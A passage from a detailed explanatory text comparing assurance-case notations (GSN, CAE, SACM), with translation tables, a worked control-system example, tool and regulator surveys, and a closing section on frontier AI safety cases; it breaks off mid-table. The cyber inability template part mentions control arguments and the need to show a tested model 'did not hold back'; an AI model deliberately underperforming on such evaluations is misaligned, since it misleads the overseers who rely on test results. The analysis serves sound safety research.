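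In the table, the SACM column follows SCSC's code and rules for GSN.

| GSN element | SACM element | CAE element |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | Claim |
| Strategy | ArgumentReasoning | Argument |
| Solution | ArtifactReference | Evidence |
| Assumption | Claim marked "assumed" | A claim with nothing beneath it |
| Justification | Claim marked "axiomatic" | Text in the argument node |
| Context that refers to a document | ArtifactReference | "Other" node, or text in the claim |
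| Context that explains something | Claim marked "axiomatic" | "Other" node, or text in the claim |
| SupportedBy, from goal to goal | AssertedInference | "Is subclaim of" |
| SupportedBy, from goal to solution | AssertedEvidence | "Is evidence for" |
| InContextOf | AssertedContext | None |
| Module | ArgumentPackage | Package, in the draft annex |

SCSC's *SACM 2.1 Argumentation Example* says that GSN diagrams can be "fully translated" to SACM, but this doesn't guarantee that the result can then be translated to CAE. OMG's SACM annex maps a CAE "other" node to a comment, a constraint, a group or a dependency, but maps a GSN context to an artefact. GSN solutions and CAE evidence are also artefacts, so a converter could mistakenly turn a context node that refers to a hazard list into evidence for the claim beside it. To avoid this, the converter has to check which kind of link the node came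 with, but the CAE half of the annex has no link for context.

### Where the two mappings disagree

| GSN element | SCSC's rules for SACM 2.1 | Draft annex for SACM 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A note on the inference | A node in the chain, with inferences above and below it |
| Context | A claim or a reference to an artefact, depending on what it says | Always an artefact |
| Assumption | A claim linked as context | A claim linked as a premise |
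| Justification | A claim linked as context | A claim linked as a premise |
| Several goals under one strategy | One inference with several premises | A separate inference for each link |

Some differences may only reflect the change of version. OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4* describes the move between those two versions as fairly straightforward, with some new names. The differences in the table involve more than names, though.

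The difference over assumptions matters most for a translation into CAE. Under SCSC's rules, the assumption that the kettle stands on a level surface is background, and CAE has no link for background. Under the draft annex it is a premise, so it would naturally become another subclaim. The annex is closer to the logic here, because the kettle maker's claim depends on the surface being level. But the annex also treats justifications as premises, which fits badly because a justification in GSN does not change the meaning of a claim. A reviewer who disagreed with the reason for a choice would appear to have refuted a premise.

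SCSC distinguishes context nodes that explain something from those that refer to a document. The annex puts both in one category, so "Shutdown ends at 60 °C" would be stored as if it were a document. SCSC's approach is more sensible, but it loses information needed to convert the case back to GSN. Explanatory contexts and justifications both become axiomatic claims linked as context, and the file doesn't record which was which. If a tool picks the wrong one, the statement's scope changes, because a GSN context covers the whole argument beneath it and a justification covers only one element. The code published with the rules doesn't follow them here, and leaves explanatory contexts as ordinary claims.

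### Strategies in SACM

In GSN, a strategy is a node between a goal and its supporting goals. In SACM 2.1, the inference runs directly from the supporting claims to the claim above, and the reasoning is a note on that inference. SCSC's rules for converting GSN to SACM remove the strategy node and turn its text into the note. SCSC warns that converting SACM to GSN needs "special care".

For an ordinary inference, the reverse step is easy. The tool turns the note into a strategy, then draws arrows from the upper goal to the strategy and from the strategy to the supporting goals. But SACM also allows reasoning on a link between a claim and its evidence. GSN does not allow an arrow from a strategy to a solution, so the tool would need an extra goal that nobody has written.

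SACM 2.3 leaves it unclear how a diagram should show the reasoning. It has a symbol for ArgumentReasoning and relates reasoning to inferences, but it does not define what a line between the two means. David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation reported this problem in February 2026, and OMG listed it as open in June. The line might attach a note, or it might make the reasoning a source of the inference, which Wheeler describes as a "visible premise or warrant". Two tools could therefore save different files for the same drawing.

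Wheeler recommends allowing reasoning as a source but considers the other solution plausible. The two solutions differ much as the notations do, since a note is like a GSN strategy and a premise is more like the argument node in Assurance 2.0.

The annex represents the CAE argument node as both a "join", an element that combines several subclaims, and an ArgumentReasoning. This keeps the subclaims together, as they are in CAE. However, OMG's draft makes support for joins a separate, optional requirement, so a tool could conform to SACM 2.4 without being able to read this part of a CAE case properly.

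### Groups of goals and unfinished branches

The standard treats all the links from a goal to its supporting goals as one inference. The annex makes every link binary, which loses this grouping unless a tool adds a join. SCSC's code keeps the goals under one strategy together but creates a separate inference for each strategy. If the kettle argument has one strategy for electrical hazards and another for heat hazards, it would become two inferences to the same claim. A converter that treated each inference as a complete argument could produce a CAE case in which dealing with electrical hazards is enough to make the kettle safe.

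The code also loses some marks for unfinished work. A goal with a hollow diamond becomes a claim that needs support, and a goal with blanks to fill in becomes an abstract claim. But no branch of the code covers a goal that has both marks and is not waiting for support from another module. That goal would become an ordinary claim, and only its curly brackets would show that it is unfinished. The code also drops a hollow diamond under a strategy. These look like oversights that a programmer could fix easily, but anyone who used the code as published would have to check for them.

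### The control system example in CAE

The GSN standard introduces the notation with an argument that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The argument has 22 elements: eight goals, two strategies, six contexts, an assumption, a justification and four solutions. Holloway's text versions, described earlier, come from an older drawing that also has eight goals and four solutions, but only one strategy and no assumption.

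The argument has three main steps:

- G1, that the system is acceptably safe, rests directly on G2 and G3.
- G2, that all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated, rests through strategy S1 on G4, G5 and G6, one for each hazard. Formal verification shows that hazard H1 cannot occur. A fault tree analysis puts the yearly probability of H2 below one in a million and that of H3 below one in a thousand.
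- G3, that the software's integrity levels suit the hazards, rests through strategy S2 on G7 and G8. These state that the primary protection system reached level 4 and the secondary one level 2, and each has process evidence.

This layout has 14 SupportedBy arrows, which the annex would store as 14 relationships. SCSC's code would produce nine relationships if the tool stores each arrow separately, because the arrows to and from the strategies collapse into two inferences. The two arrows under G1 would still become two inferences, although GSN treats them as one inference.

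Translating the argument into basic CAE is straightforward. Goals become claims, strategies become argument nodes, and solutions become evidence. The contexts go into the wording of the claims or into "other" nodes, the justification J1 becomes a sentence in an argument node, and the assumption A1 becomes a claim with nothing beneath it. G2 and G3 can link directly to G1 because basic CAE does not require an argument node.

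The CAE blocks require more:

| Step | What GSN provides | What the CAE version still needs |
|---|---|---|
| G2 and G3 support G1 | Two arrows | An argument node, and a side-claim that G2 and G3 are enough |
| G4, G5 and G6 support G2 | Strategy S1 | A side-claim that the list contains only these three hazards and that the limits are right for them |
| G7 and G8 support G3 | Strategy S2 | A side-claim that these are the right levels, and that no other software matters |
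| Solutions support the lowest goals | A reference to each item | A claim about what each item measured |

### Inventing the argument under G1

Nothing in the GSN diagram explains why G2 and G3 together make the system safe, so the translator has to work it out. There are at least three plausible answers:

1. Safety has two parts, dealing with the hazards and developing the software well. This is a decomposition, and its side-claim is that there is no third part.
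2. Some standard defines "acceptably safe" as meeting both conditions. This is a concretion, and its side-claim is that the definition is appropriate.
3. G3 is really a reason to trust G2. The fault trees may assume that the protection systems rarely fail, and careful development is a reason to believe it. G3 then belongs lower down, under the claims about H2 and H3.

These answers produce different CAE cases. Suppose an auditor finds that the secondary protection system reached only level 1. Under the first two answers, G1 loses one of its supports and the hazard figures are unaffected. Under the third, the figures are in doubt and the engineers should recalculate them. A reviewer who received only the CAE version could not tell that the translator had chosen among these answers.

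### The assumption A1

Assumption A1 is that all hazards have been identified. An Assurance 2.0 author can keep it as an assumption, as long as the case marks it as one. This matches the original, in which nobody had to support A1. If the translator makes A1 an ordinary side-claim instead, somebody has to find evidence for it. The CAE case would probably be better, but it would no longer be a translation of the same argument. It would also look unfinished until the evidence arrived, and the customer might blame the supplier for a gap that the supplier's notation had allowed.

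The translator also has to decide which step needs A1. In CAE, A1 belongs as a side-claim on the step from G2 and G3 to G1, because G2 covers only *identified* hazards. If the team had missed a hazard H4, then G4, G5, G6 and G2 could all still be true, but G1 would be false. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's introductory example of an assumption attaches the statement about hazards to the strategy that argues over them, so the obvious translation would instead make A1 the side-claim for S1.

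This misplacement is easy to overlook in GSN, because a reader sees the assumption somewhere near the hazards and moves on. A side-claim in the CAE blocks has to justify its own step, so the translator has a reason to notice the misplacement. The side-claim that S1 needs is much simpler, and somebody can check it in a few minutes by comparing the hazard list with the three goals.

### Contexts and evidence

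Each context needs a similar decision. "Control System Definition" could become part of the claim, as in "The control system described in the design document is acceptably safe to operate". That is right if the node only identifies the system. If the author meant that the installed system matches the document, one of the readings Graydon found, the CAE version needs a side-claim and evidence from an inspection.

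Moving contexts into text can also duplicate them, just as Holloway's outline has to mention the hazard list twice. A translator who writes "the hazards in reference Y" into two claims has to update both if the list moves to another document. Restating the list's contents is riskier, because a claim that refers to "the three identified hazards" goes out of date when the team adds a fourth, even though no one has edited the CAE case.

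Copying the evidence into CAE is easy, but translating it well is harder. "Formal verification" can become a CAE evidence node under the claim that H1 has been eliminated, but an evidence incorporation block should have a claim about something measured. To write that claim, the translator has to open the report and find out what the team verified. If it was a model of the control system, the CAE version also needs a substitution step from the model to the real system. The GSN case may have depended on the same step without showing it.

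### Translating it back

Suppose the translator makes one side-claim for each of the three main steps, moves all the contexts and J1 into text, and leaves the evidence attached to the lowest claims. A colleague who hasn't seen the original then converts the CAE case back into GSN, turning every claim into a goal and every argument node into a strategy.

| Element | Original GSN | After the round trip |
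|---|---|---|
| Goals | 8 | 11 |
| Strategies | 2 | 3 |
| Solutions | 4 | 4 |
| Contexts | 6 | 0 |
| Assumptions | 1 | 0 |
| Justifications | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 18 |

The three extra goals are the side-claims. They sit beside the ordinary supporting goals, and nothing shows that they are there to make the others sufficient. A1 is now one of the extra goals, so it needs support, which it did not need before. The translator invented the extra strategy under G1, but it looks as authoritative as the two the original author wrote.

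The contexts are now extra words in the goals. The colleague could extract them again, but there is no rule for deciding which words of a claim used to be a context. The contexts also no longer apply automatically to the lower goals. The definition of the control system, for example, applies to them only if their wording repeats it or the reader assumes it.

A different CAE translator might have attached evidence to an argument node, for example by citing the guidelines that set the integrity levels in the node above G7 and G8. Version 3 of the GSN standard does not permit a strategy to link directly to a solution, so the colleague would have to write a goal between them, such as "The guidelines require level 4 for the primary protection system". The CAE translator may have meant exactly that, or may only have wanted to show where the method came from. SCSC's code includes a branch for strategies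 linked to solutions, so it would convert the diagram even though Version 3 does not permit it.

### Modules, confidence arguments and doubts

Translation can lose more from a case larger than the control system example. Suppose the hazard argument is in its own module and the main argument refers to G2 through an "away goal", which is a copy of a goal that points to the original in another module. Both mappings store this in SACM as a claim that cites another claim. Basic CAE has no such element, so G2 would become an ordinary claim with nothing beneath it, and a reviewer could think it was unsupported. Copying in the whole hazard argument would avoid that but leave two versions to maintain.

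Confidence arguments are harder to carry over. If the GSN author put an Assurance Claim Point on the link to the fault tree, the argument behind it might be that the failure rates came from a reliable database. The nearest equivalent in the CAE blocks is a side-claim, so the translator has to decide whether the step depends on the database. SCSC's rules are older than Version 3 and don't cover Assurance Claim Points. According to OMG's list of issues, SACM also needs a way for a claim to refer to an element of the case itself, as a confidence claim must.

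The draft annex represents challenges by setting a flag that marks a link as a counter-argument. Defeaters in Assurance 2.0 cannot point to links, so a challenge to the link between G1 and its supporting goals would have to move to the argument node that the translator created. SACM 2.3 also makes "assumed" and "defeated" two values of the same field. If a customer defeats A1 by finding a missing hazard, the file can record that A1 is defeated or that it was an assumption, but not both.

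Assurance 2.0 cases lose information when translated in the other direction. According to the issues list, SACM supports only inductive arguments and cannot record the strength of evidence the way Assurance 2.0 does. The draft of version 2.4 adds support for deductive arguments and evidence strength, but both are optional. A tool that supports only the required parts could read a case in which every step is marked as deductive and write it out without the marks.

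### Which conversions need a person

Converting the boxes is mostly mechanical, in the sense that two competent people working separately would produce the same result, but converting the reasons is not.

| Conversion | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|
| Goal to claim, or claim to goal | Nothing |
| Solution under a goal to evidence under a claim, or back | Nothing |
| Strategy to a basic CAE argument node | Nothing |
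| CAE argument node to strategy | Whether the text contains a reason that needs a goal of its own |
| Strategy to a CAE block | Which of the five blocks it is, and what the side-claim says |
| Step with no strategy to a CAE block | Why the subclaims are enough |
| Assumption to CAE | Whether it needs support, and which step depends on it |
| Context to CAE | Whether it defines, claims or only informs |
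| Side-claim to GSN | Whether it becomes a goal or an assumption |
| Evidence on an argument node to GSN | What the evidence is supposed to show |
| Confidence argument to a CAE block | Whether the step fails without it |

Ideally, the original author should decide, since they may remember the reason. If the author has left the company, the translator's answers are guesses, and the translator should note this in the case. A comment such as "Argument supplied during translation" beside the new node under G1 is quick to write and would show the reviewer where to ask questions.

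### What tools convert

A tool that draws both notations may not convert between them. Adelard's ASCE, for example, draws both, but an author turning a GSN case into CAE blocks still has to answer the questions in the table.

SCSC describes its rules for translating between GSN and SACM as working in both directions, but its published code only converts GSN to SACM. SCSC doesn't cover CAE, except to note that people could define similar translations for other notations. A tool maker who wanted to go from GSN to CAE would have to write the SACM-to-CAE half, perhaps from the draft annex, and the two halves treat strategies, contexts and assumptions differently.

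Denney, Pai and Pohl describe AdvoCATE, a NASA tool that translates cases to and from several formats, including those of other widely used safety case tools. It mainly supports GSN, so it probably helps most with moving a GSN case from one program to another. Such a move avoids most of the questions about reasons because the notation stays the same.

verocase, an open-source program published by David Wheeler, avoids conversion by keeping the argument in one indented text file and generating both GSN and SACM diagrams from it. Its documentation says only that it "might someday" support CAE. The program also reports errors such as circular arguments and references to undefined elements. It requires each package of the argument to be a hierarchy, so the fault tree analysis in the control system example would appear in full once, and a link would refer to it the second time. Because both diagrams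 come from the same file, they cannot drift apart. But the program can draw only what the author wrote, and a file with no reasoning under G1 will produce two diagrams with no reasoning under G1.

Martin (2021), in *The treatment of GSN in RAAML*, objected that the Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML), an OMG standard like SACM, defined GSN in its own way instead of building on SACM. The group responsible for RAAML replied that its version faithfully represents the core of GSN, and deferred the matter. Two tools could therefore both follow an OMG standard for GSN and still need a converter between them.

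Where a step lacks a reason, a GSN-to-CAE converter could create a blank argument node and a blank side-claim, and give the side-claim SACM's "needsSupport" status. For the control system, this would produce three blank side-claims, one for each main step. The diagram would look worse than one with invented reasons, but the reviewer could see exactly what the supplier still had to explain.

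## Why engineers and regulators choose one notation

A company that has written its safety cases in one notation has a good reason to keep using it, because switching means answering every question that comes up in translating between notations. Engineers usually make their first choice for practical reasons, some stronger than others.

### Who looks after the rules

The Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes the GSN standard free of charge, and a working group revises it. CAE has no equivalent, and its rules are in Adelard's documentation and in papers by Robin Bloomfield and his colleagues. For SACM 2.3, OMG directs readers to a GSN community site for details of how GSN maps to the metamodel, and to Adelard's website for CAE.

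A customer who writes "GSN Version 3" into a contract has named one document, and both sides can look up what it allows. If the contract asks for "CAE", the customer still has to say which of its three layers they mean. The operator of a nuclear plant may also need its safety case to make sense in 40 years, when the firm that invented the notation might have closed. A committee doesn't guarantee that a notation will be maintained either, since work on the GSN standard has stalled before.

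A standard also lets people check what they have been taught. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation*, a page about its software, describes a GSN solution as evidence for a goal or a strategy, but Version 3 of the standard does not let a solution support a strategy. The page also wrongly lists one of Adelard's example CAE arguments, the reason about wiring standards, as a GSN strategy. Someone who learned GSN from this page could find both mistakes by reading the standard. CAE has no independent document to check a description against.

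### What regulators and standards ask for

Companies often write safety cases because a standard, regulation or contract requires them to. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, and 12 of them gave compliance as a motive. A regulator could therefore decide which notation a whole industry uses, but neither Britain's nuclear regulator nor its Ministry of Defence requires a particular one.

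The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires the holder of a nuclear site licence to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR states in its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), that it "does not prescribe the format of safety cases". But it expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, and the guide includes an appendix on claims-arguments-evidence structures. This vocabulary probably explains much of CAE's appeal in the British nuclear industry. However, ONR is describing what a case should contain, and a GSN diagram contains the same things under other names. In a later guide, *Safety cases*, ONR keeps the expectation but drops the appendix, and accepts that terminology will vary between companies.

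The UK Ministry of Defence covers GSN and claim trees in the same guidance and advises that cases using other approaches are not necessarily inferior. It describes claim trees as a simplified version of GSN, which fits basic CAE but not the CAE blocks. But the guidance gives more help to someone who picks GSN. It explains GSN's symbols, its worked example is in GSN, and its reading list has four papers that York researchers wrote or co-wrote and one from Adelard.

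Defence engineers were already using GSN in 2004, in the safety case for the RAF's Tornado jet. *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) explains the symbols, presumably because some readers had never seen them. The Safety and Reliability Society (SARS) gives GSN a chapter in a manual on the reliability of defence equipment. SARS's *Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* suggests using it for reliability claims and even legal cases. An engineer who joins a defence project is therefore likely to meet GSN first, whatever official guidance permits.

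According to Diemert and colleagues, car makers have had to write a safety case for electronics and software since the first edition of the standard ISO 26262 in 2011. *Security Assurance Cases* reports that a newer standard, ISO/SAE 21434, also requires a cybersecurity case. Both accounts describe a duty to produce a case, which an engineer could write in either notation. Either notation can also express the claims, argumentation and evidence of the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2.

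### How many people use each notation

GSN is probably the more common notation, though few people have counted. The most careful count is in *Security Assurance Cases*, which reviews 51 papers on security cases, selected from the 8,440 results of a January 2019 search of three databases. Of the 41 papers that name at least one notation, 26 name GSN, nine CAE, six plain text, three an extension of CAE and one concept maps. A later thesis, *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), counts the same 51 papers again and finds 27 for GSN and nine for CAE. Four of those nine also suggest GSN.

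These figures describe what researchers propose, and only 12 of the 51 papers have an author from industry. Companies usually keep their safety cases confidential, so a notation that consultants use for their clients could be common without appearing in many papers.

Surveys of practitioners come closer to measuring use. Diemert and colleagues report their own interviews and summarise two earlier questionnaires, one by Nair and colleagues in 2012 and one by Almendra and colleagues in 2022.

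| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues, 2012 | 52 practitioners | They rarely used graphical notations and preferred text |
| Almendra and colleagues, 2022 | 31 practitioners and researchers | 52% used GSN and 26% used text |
| Diemert and colleagues, 2024 | 19 practitioners | 17 had used a structured notation, 13 had used narrative text, and 11 had used both |

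Only the 2022 survey gives a figure for GSN itself. Even if its 31 respondents had been a random sample, the true share could be from about a third to just over two thirds. The 17 people in the 2024 interviews had used "structured notations", which include GSN, CAE and others.

Diemert and colleagues conclude that structured notations have spread since 2012. That is plausible, but they asked about experience, so someone who drew one diagram 20 years ago would count. They also recruited participants from their own professional networks. Of the 19 participants, 13 were in North America and only four were in the United Kingdom, where both notations began.

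Other papers simply state that GSN is the most popular notation. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) cites *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei et al., 2019) for this. The 2019 paper describes GSN as "widely accepted and adopted", mentions a survey in which 32 tools supported it, and calls CAE popular too. The number of tools doesn't show how many people use GSN, but it does matter to someone choosing software.

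### Tools, training and patterns

In 2015, every tool that Rushby described could draw GSN, but only Adelard's ASCE could also draw CAE. People told him that ASCE was the most widely used tool for GSN. Adelard, which sells ASCE, still calls it the most widely used commercial tool for GSN. A company that buys ASCE can use either notation, so the software gives it no reason to prefer one.

A long list of tools can also be misleading, as Rushby found that most of those listed on the GSN standard's website no longer seemed to be available. The remaining tools were useful mainly because they worked with other software. ISCaDE connects to DOORS, which many engineering companies use to manage requirements. Astah's GSN editor comes from a company whose design tools are widely used in Japan. The Safety Case Toolkit can turn a whole case into a website, so a regulator can probably read it without having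 the tool. A team that already uses DOORS therefore has a good reason to choose GSN that is unrelated to the quality of its arguments.

GSN is also easier to learn without paying a consultant. Half of its standard is guidance, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club hosts introductions such as Kelly (2003), which explains safety cases and GSN to engineers used to prescriptive safety codes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* notes that the notations come with methods for using them, such as the six-step method for GSN. With CAE, a beginner has to piece together guidance from the blocks and the papers on Assurance 2.0.

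Basic CAE, however, has less to learn. One person whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed complained about "all kinds of stuff added that's unnecessary" in structured notations, citing context, solutions and packages. Three others also criticized structured notations, though most of the 19 interviewees liked them. An engineer who writes one safety case every few years might reasonably prefer the notation with fewer symbols to remember.

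Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, also say that safety-critical industries favour CAE for its simplicity and traceability. They think people are now moving to GSN because of CAE's rigid tree structure. This is a poor reason to switch, because CAE does not require a tree.

Ready-made patterns are a better reason for choosing GSN. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found 92 papers on patterns, published between 2003 and 2023, and mentions an online catalogue of 45 patterns. An engineer arguing that a braking system is safe may find most of the structure already published, with GSN's symbols marking the parts to fill in.

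The 92 papers probably overstate the difference between the notations, because Odu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "safety case pattern" and "argument pattern", which are GSN terms. Adelard calls its versions templates and blocks, so the search would have missed a paper about those unless it also used the word "pattern". Wei and colleagues also list patterns, modules and finer decomposition as GSN's advantages over CAE. This is fair for basic CAE, but the CAE blocks divide an argument at least as finely, and ASCE supports modules in both notations.

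### Language models that write and review cases

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to draft safety cases, mostly in GSN. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) had GPT-4 write them in structured prose that follows GSN and can be redrawn as a diagram. *Automatic Instantiation* covers models that fill in the blanks in patterns, and *SmartGSN* (2024) offers similar help online. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this research and found that most work on writing cases uses GSN, while most work on finding defeaters uses eliminative argumentation.

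Yu and colleagues then tested whether models could review cases. They chose GSN because it is the most widely used graphical notation, and collected five published, human-written cases. The models reviewed four of them, which covered a lane-keeping system, the part of a self-driving car that predicts how other road users will move, a pump for painkillers and a messaging server. The fifth was an example in some of the prompts.

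The diagrams were converted to structured prose, and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed each case against the four stages of review in GSN's guidance, which run from understanding the argument to looking for ways to defeat it. There were three styles of prompt, and each combination ran five times, which gave 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 960 reviews.

Each model also graded the cases from 1 (correct) to 5 (full of errors). The models' average grades were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but their agreement on individual cases was close to what chance would produce. Yu and colleagues measured it with a statistic that is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and got values between −0.16 and 0.15. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that the cases were mediocre.

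There was no answer key, so one of the researchers scored all 960 reviews, also from 1 (best) to 5. With a plain prompt, the average scores for how informative the reviews were ranged from 2.65 to 3.65. When the prompt set out the steps of a review, the averages improved to between 1.1 and 2.05. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, followed by GPT-4.1. All four models sometimes made up details, such as goals that were not in the case.

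In one of the better reviews, DeepSeek-R1 found that the goal about the pump delivering too much painkiller had nothing beneath it, and suggested adding test results and a hazard analysis. The advice is useful, but any tool that checks for unsupported goals would have found the gap. The models also sometimes missed duplicate labels, which a few lines of code could list. The experiment does not show whether a model would detect a missing hazard, which is much harder and more important. All four models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

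The experiment didn't depend on GSN's shapes, because the models only read text. Researchers could repeat it with CAE cases if enough of them were public and reviewers agreed on what to check. GSN was the convenient choice because it already had public cases and a published list of checks, and each study of this kind makes it more convenient for the next one.

Models seem to be better at writing the boxes than at connecting them. Ikhwantri and Marijan compared 217 cases written by models with human versions of the same kind. In one group, 99 per cent of the human statements had a counterpart in the model's version, and in the other 75 per cent did. The links matched much less well, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1. The low average similarity between the texts weakens the comparison, because some of the matching statements may have had little in common. So does the lack of links in the original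 data, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to add. Still, a misplaced link is a serious fault in GSN, where the links represent the inference.

They also trained software to tell the model-written cases from human ones, and it scored about 0.94 on the same scale. All the model-written cases were in GSN, while 39 of the 46 human cases in their collection were trees of claims about a drone. If the software was trained on all of these, it may have partly learned to recognise the format rather than the author.

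In Britain, ONR expects nuclear companies to be open in their safety cases about where they used artificial intelligence, including to draft text or compile arguments, and to check the results.

### How much the choice matters

Rushby thinks the specific differences between CAE and GSN are mostly matters of "emphasis and style", which is fair for the basic notations. He wrote this to explain why tools for both could store cases in one shared format.

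But Rushby also thinks the methods that come with the notations differ more than the notations do. Suppose two teams write a safety case for the same kettle. The team using GSN fills in a hazard pattern, which gives it separate goals for shocks, fires and burns. It may then link "The kettle does not overheat" to subclaims about the switch and the current without justifying the step. The team using the CAE blocks has to write a side-claim for that step, so it is more likely to think of the heat left in the plate. But it has no pattern to start from, so it could work on the cut-out for a week before anyone mentions the sharp edge on the lid.

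Nobody has tested whether real teams behave like this. If they do, most of the effect comes from the guidance, which a company can adopt without changing its notation. The GSN team could require every step to include a goal explaining why the other goals are enough. That would cost much less than retraining its engineers and translating its old safety cases, and its regulator would not have to learn new symbols.

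## Which notation authors of frontier AI safety cases have used

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose systems about as capable as the most advanced ones available. Detailed proposals for arguing that such systems are safe only began to appear in 2024, so the first writers had no earlier cases to stay consistent with and could choose either notation. The earliest major proposal used GSN, and several later ones used CAE.

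Most of this work consists of templates and sketches. A sketch sets out an argument a developer could make about a hypothetical system, often relying on evidence that nobody has collected yet. In August 2024, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a programme of such sketches for models more advanced than any that existed then.

### From GSN to CAE

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain four kinds of argument using the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service says it is safe (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the judgement of other AI systems that people have good reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers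 to move through these arguments in that order as AI systems become more capable.

They drew their example in GSN, "Following UK standards", and recommended it to developers. They call GSN the standard format for safety cases in the UK, which overstates its position, since neither the nuclear regulator nor the Ministry of Defence requires it. They also suggest giving each claim in the diagram a probability and combining these to estimate the overall risk, with one rule for claims that are all needed and another for claims of which any one is enough. Core GSN has no link for alternatives, so an evaluator has to work out from the text which rule applies. For two independent claims that are each 90 per cent likely to be true, the combined probability is 81 per cent if both are needed and 99 per cent if either is enough.

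Eight months later, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) used CAE to show how a developer could argue that a model lacks the skills to increase the risk of cyberattacks. Its seven authors worked at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They chose CAE because its visual syntax is "less complicated than GSN", which would help readers who knew neither notation.

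Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use CAE in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, citing the cyber template and an earlier sketch of a control argument as precedents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, also cites recent work that uses CAE. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0, which builds on the CAE blocks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at York, criticise most of this work in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and draw their own example in GSN.

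| Work | Date | Notation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | March 2024 | GSN | "Following UK standards" |
| Goemans and colleagues | November 2024 | CAE with side-claims and defeaters | "less complicated than GSN" |
| *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* | February 2025 | Assurance 2.0 | It covers both the logic of the argument and a probability for the top claim |
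| Buhl and colleagues | May 2025 | CAE with side-claims and defeaters | "Following Goemans et al. (2024) and Korbak et al. (2025)" |
| *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* | 2026 | CAE | None of its own; it cites "Recent works" that use CAE |
| Feakins and colleagues | 2026 | GSN | "a widely used notation" in high-risk industries |

Readers who know CAE may find the word "argument" confusing in this literature. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that in CAE it means the justification that links a claim to its evidence, while in logic it also includes the evidence and the conclusion. An "inability argument" is an argument in the broader sense, and making one in the cyber template takes many CAE argument nodes.

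### The cyber inability template

The template's main claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues place this under a broader claim, that the system as a whole is safe, which is outside the template.

They split cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a "Technical Non-Expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and a few weeks to spend, wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer cannot let people attack a power grid to see whether the model helps them, so it uses proxy tasks in which the model has to find a hidden string of text in a target system. These tasks are easy to grade because the model either finds the string or does not. The developer then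 chooses how to run the tests, such as fully automated runs or experiments in which people use the model, and shows that the results stay below a threshold.

Every step from claim to claim has a side-claim about why the subclaims are enough.

| Claim | Subclaims | Side-claim | Support for the side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system is safe | Cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks are each acceptable | C1.X: the list covers all major risks, and together they are acceptable | Outside assessments and standard hazard analyses |
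| Cyber risk is acceptable | So are the risks from conventional and from novel attacks | C2.x: these cover every attack | None |
| Conventional attacks are an acceptable risk | One claim for each risk model | C3.x: the selection of risk models is justified | Published risk modelling or outside checks |
| The system does not help in one risk model | It stays below the thresholds on two sets of tasks | C4.x: the tasks and thresholds are adequate | A further argument |
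| The tasks and thresholds are adequate | One claim about each | C5.x: nothing else about them matters | None |
| The system stays below the threshold on one set of tasks | One claim for each test method | C6.x: the methods suit the risk model | Expert input |
| It stays below the threshold with one test method | The recorded result | C7.x: the tests brought out the system's full ability | A further argument |
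| The tests brought out its full ability | The testers tried hard enough, and the system did not hold back | C8.x: there are no other important causes | None |

This is more thorough than the basic notation requires, but three of the side-claims have no evidence. Goemans and colleagues' definitions of conventional and novel attacks don't cover every attack, although they consider C2.x logically true on the grounds that the two are opposites. A conventional attack uses techniques that people understand well and currently observe, and a novel one uses speculative AI capabilities and unknown methods. A secret technique that an intelligence service already uses but few people understand fits neither definition. Defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional would fix this. The other branch, which relies on monitoring for new attacks and responding to them, would then have to cover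 more attacks.

C8.x has a similar gap. The template defines insufficient effort as falling short of what the attacker could foreseeably do. If somebody discovers a surprising new way of prompting the model a month after release, the test results are too low even though the testers tried hard enough and the model did not hold back.

Another weak point is the choice of risk models. Developers following the template must test at least the easiest ones, because a system that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. However, such a system could still help a more skilled attacker. A data analyst may be unable to use a half-correct description of a software flaw, while an experienced hacker could finish the work in an afternoon. A reviewer would raise this at C3.x.

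### One step redrawn in GSN

The step from a risk model to proxy tasks is probably the most important, because it connects an exercise to a real attack. In GSN it would look like this:

| The template in CAE | What it states | The same content in GSN |
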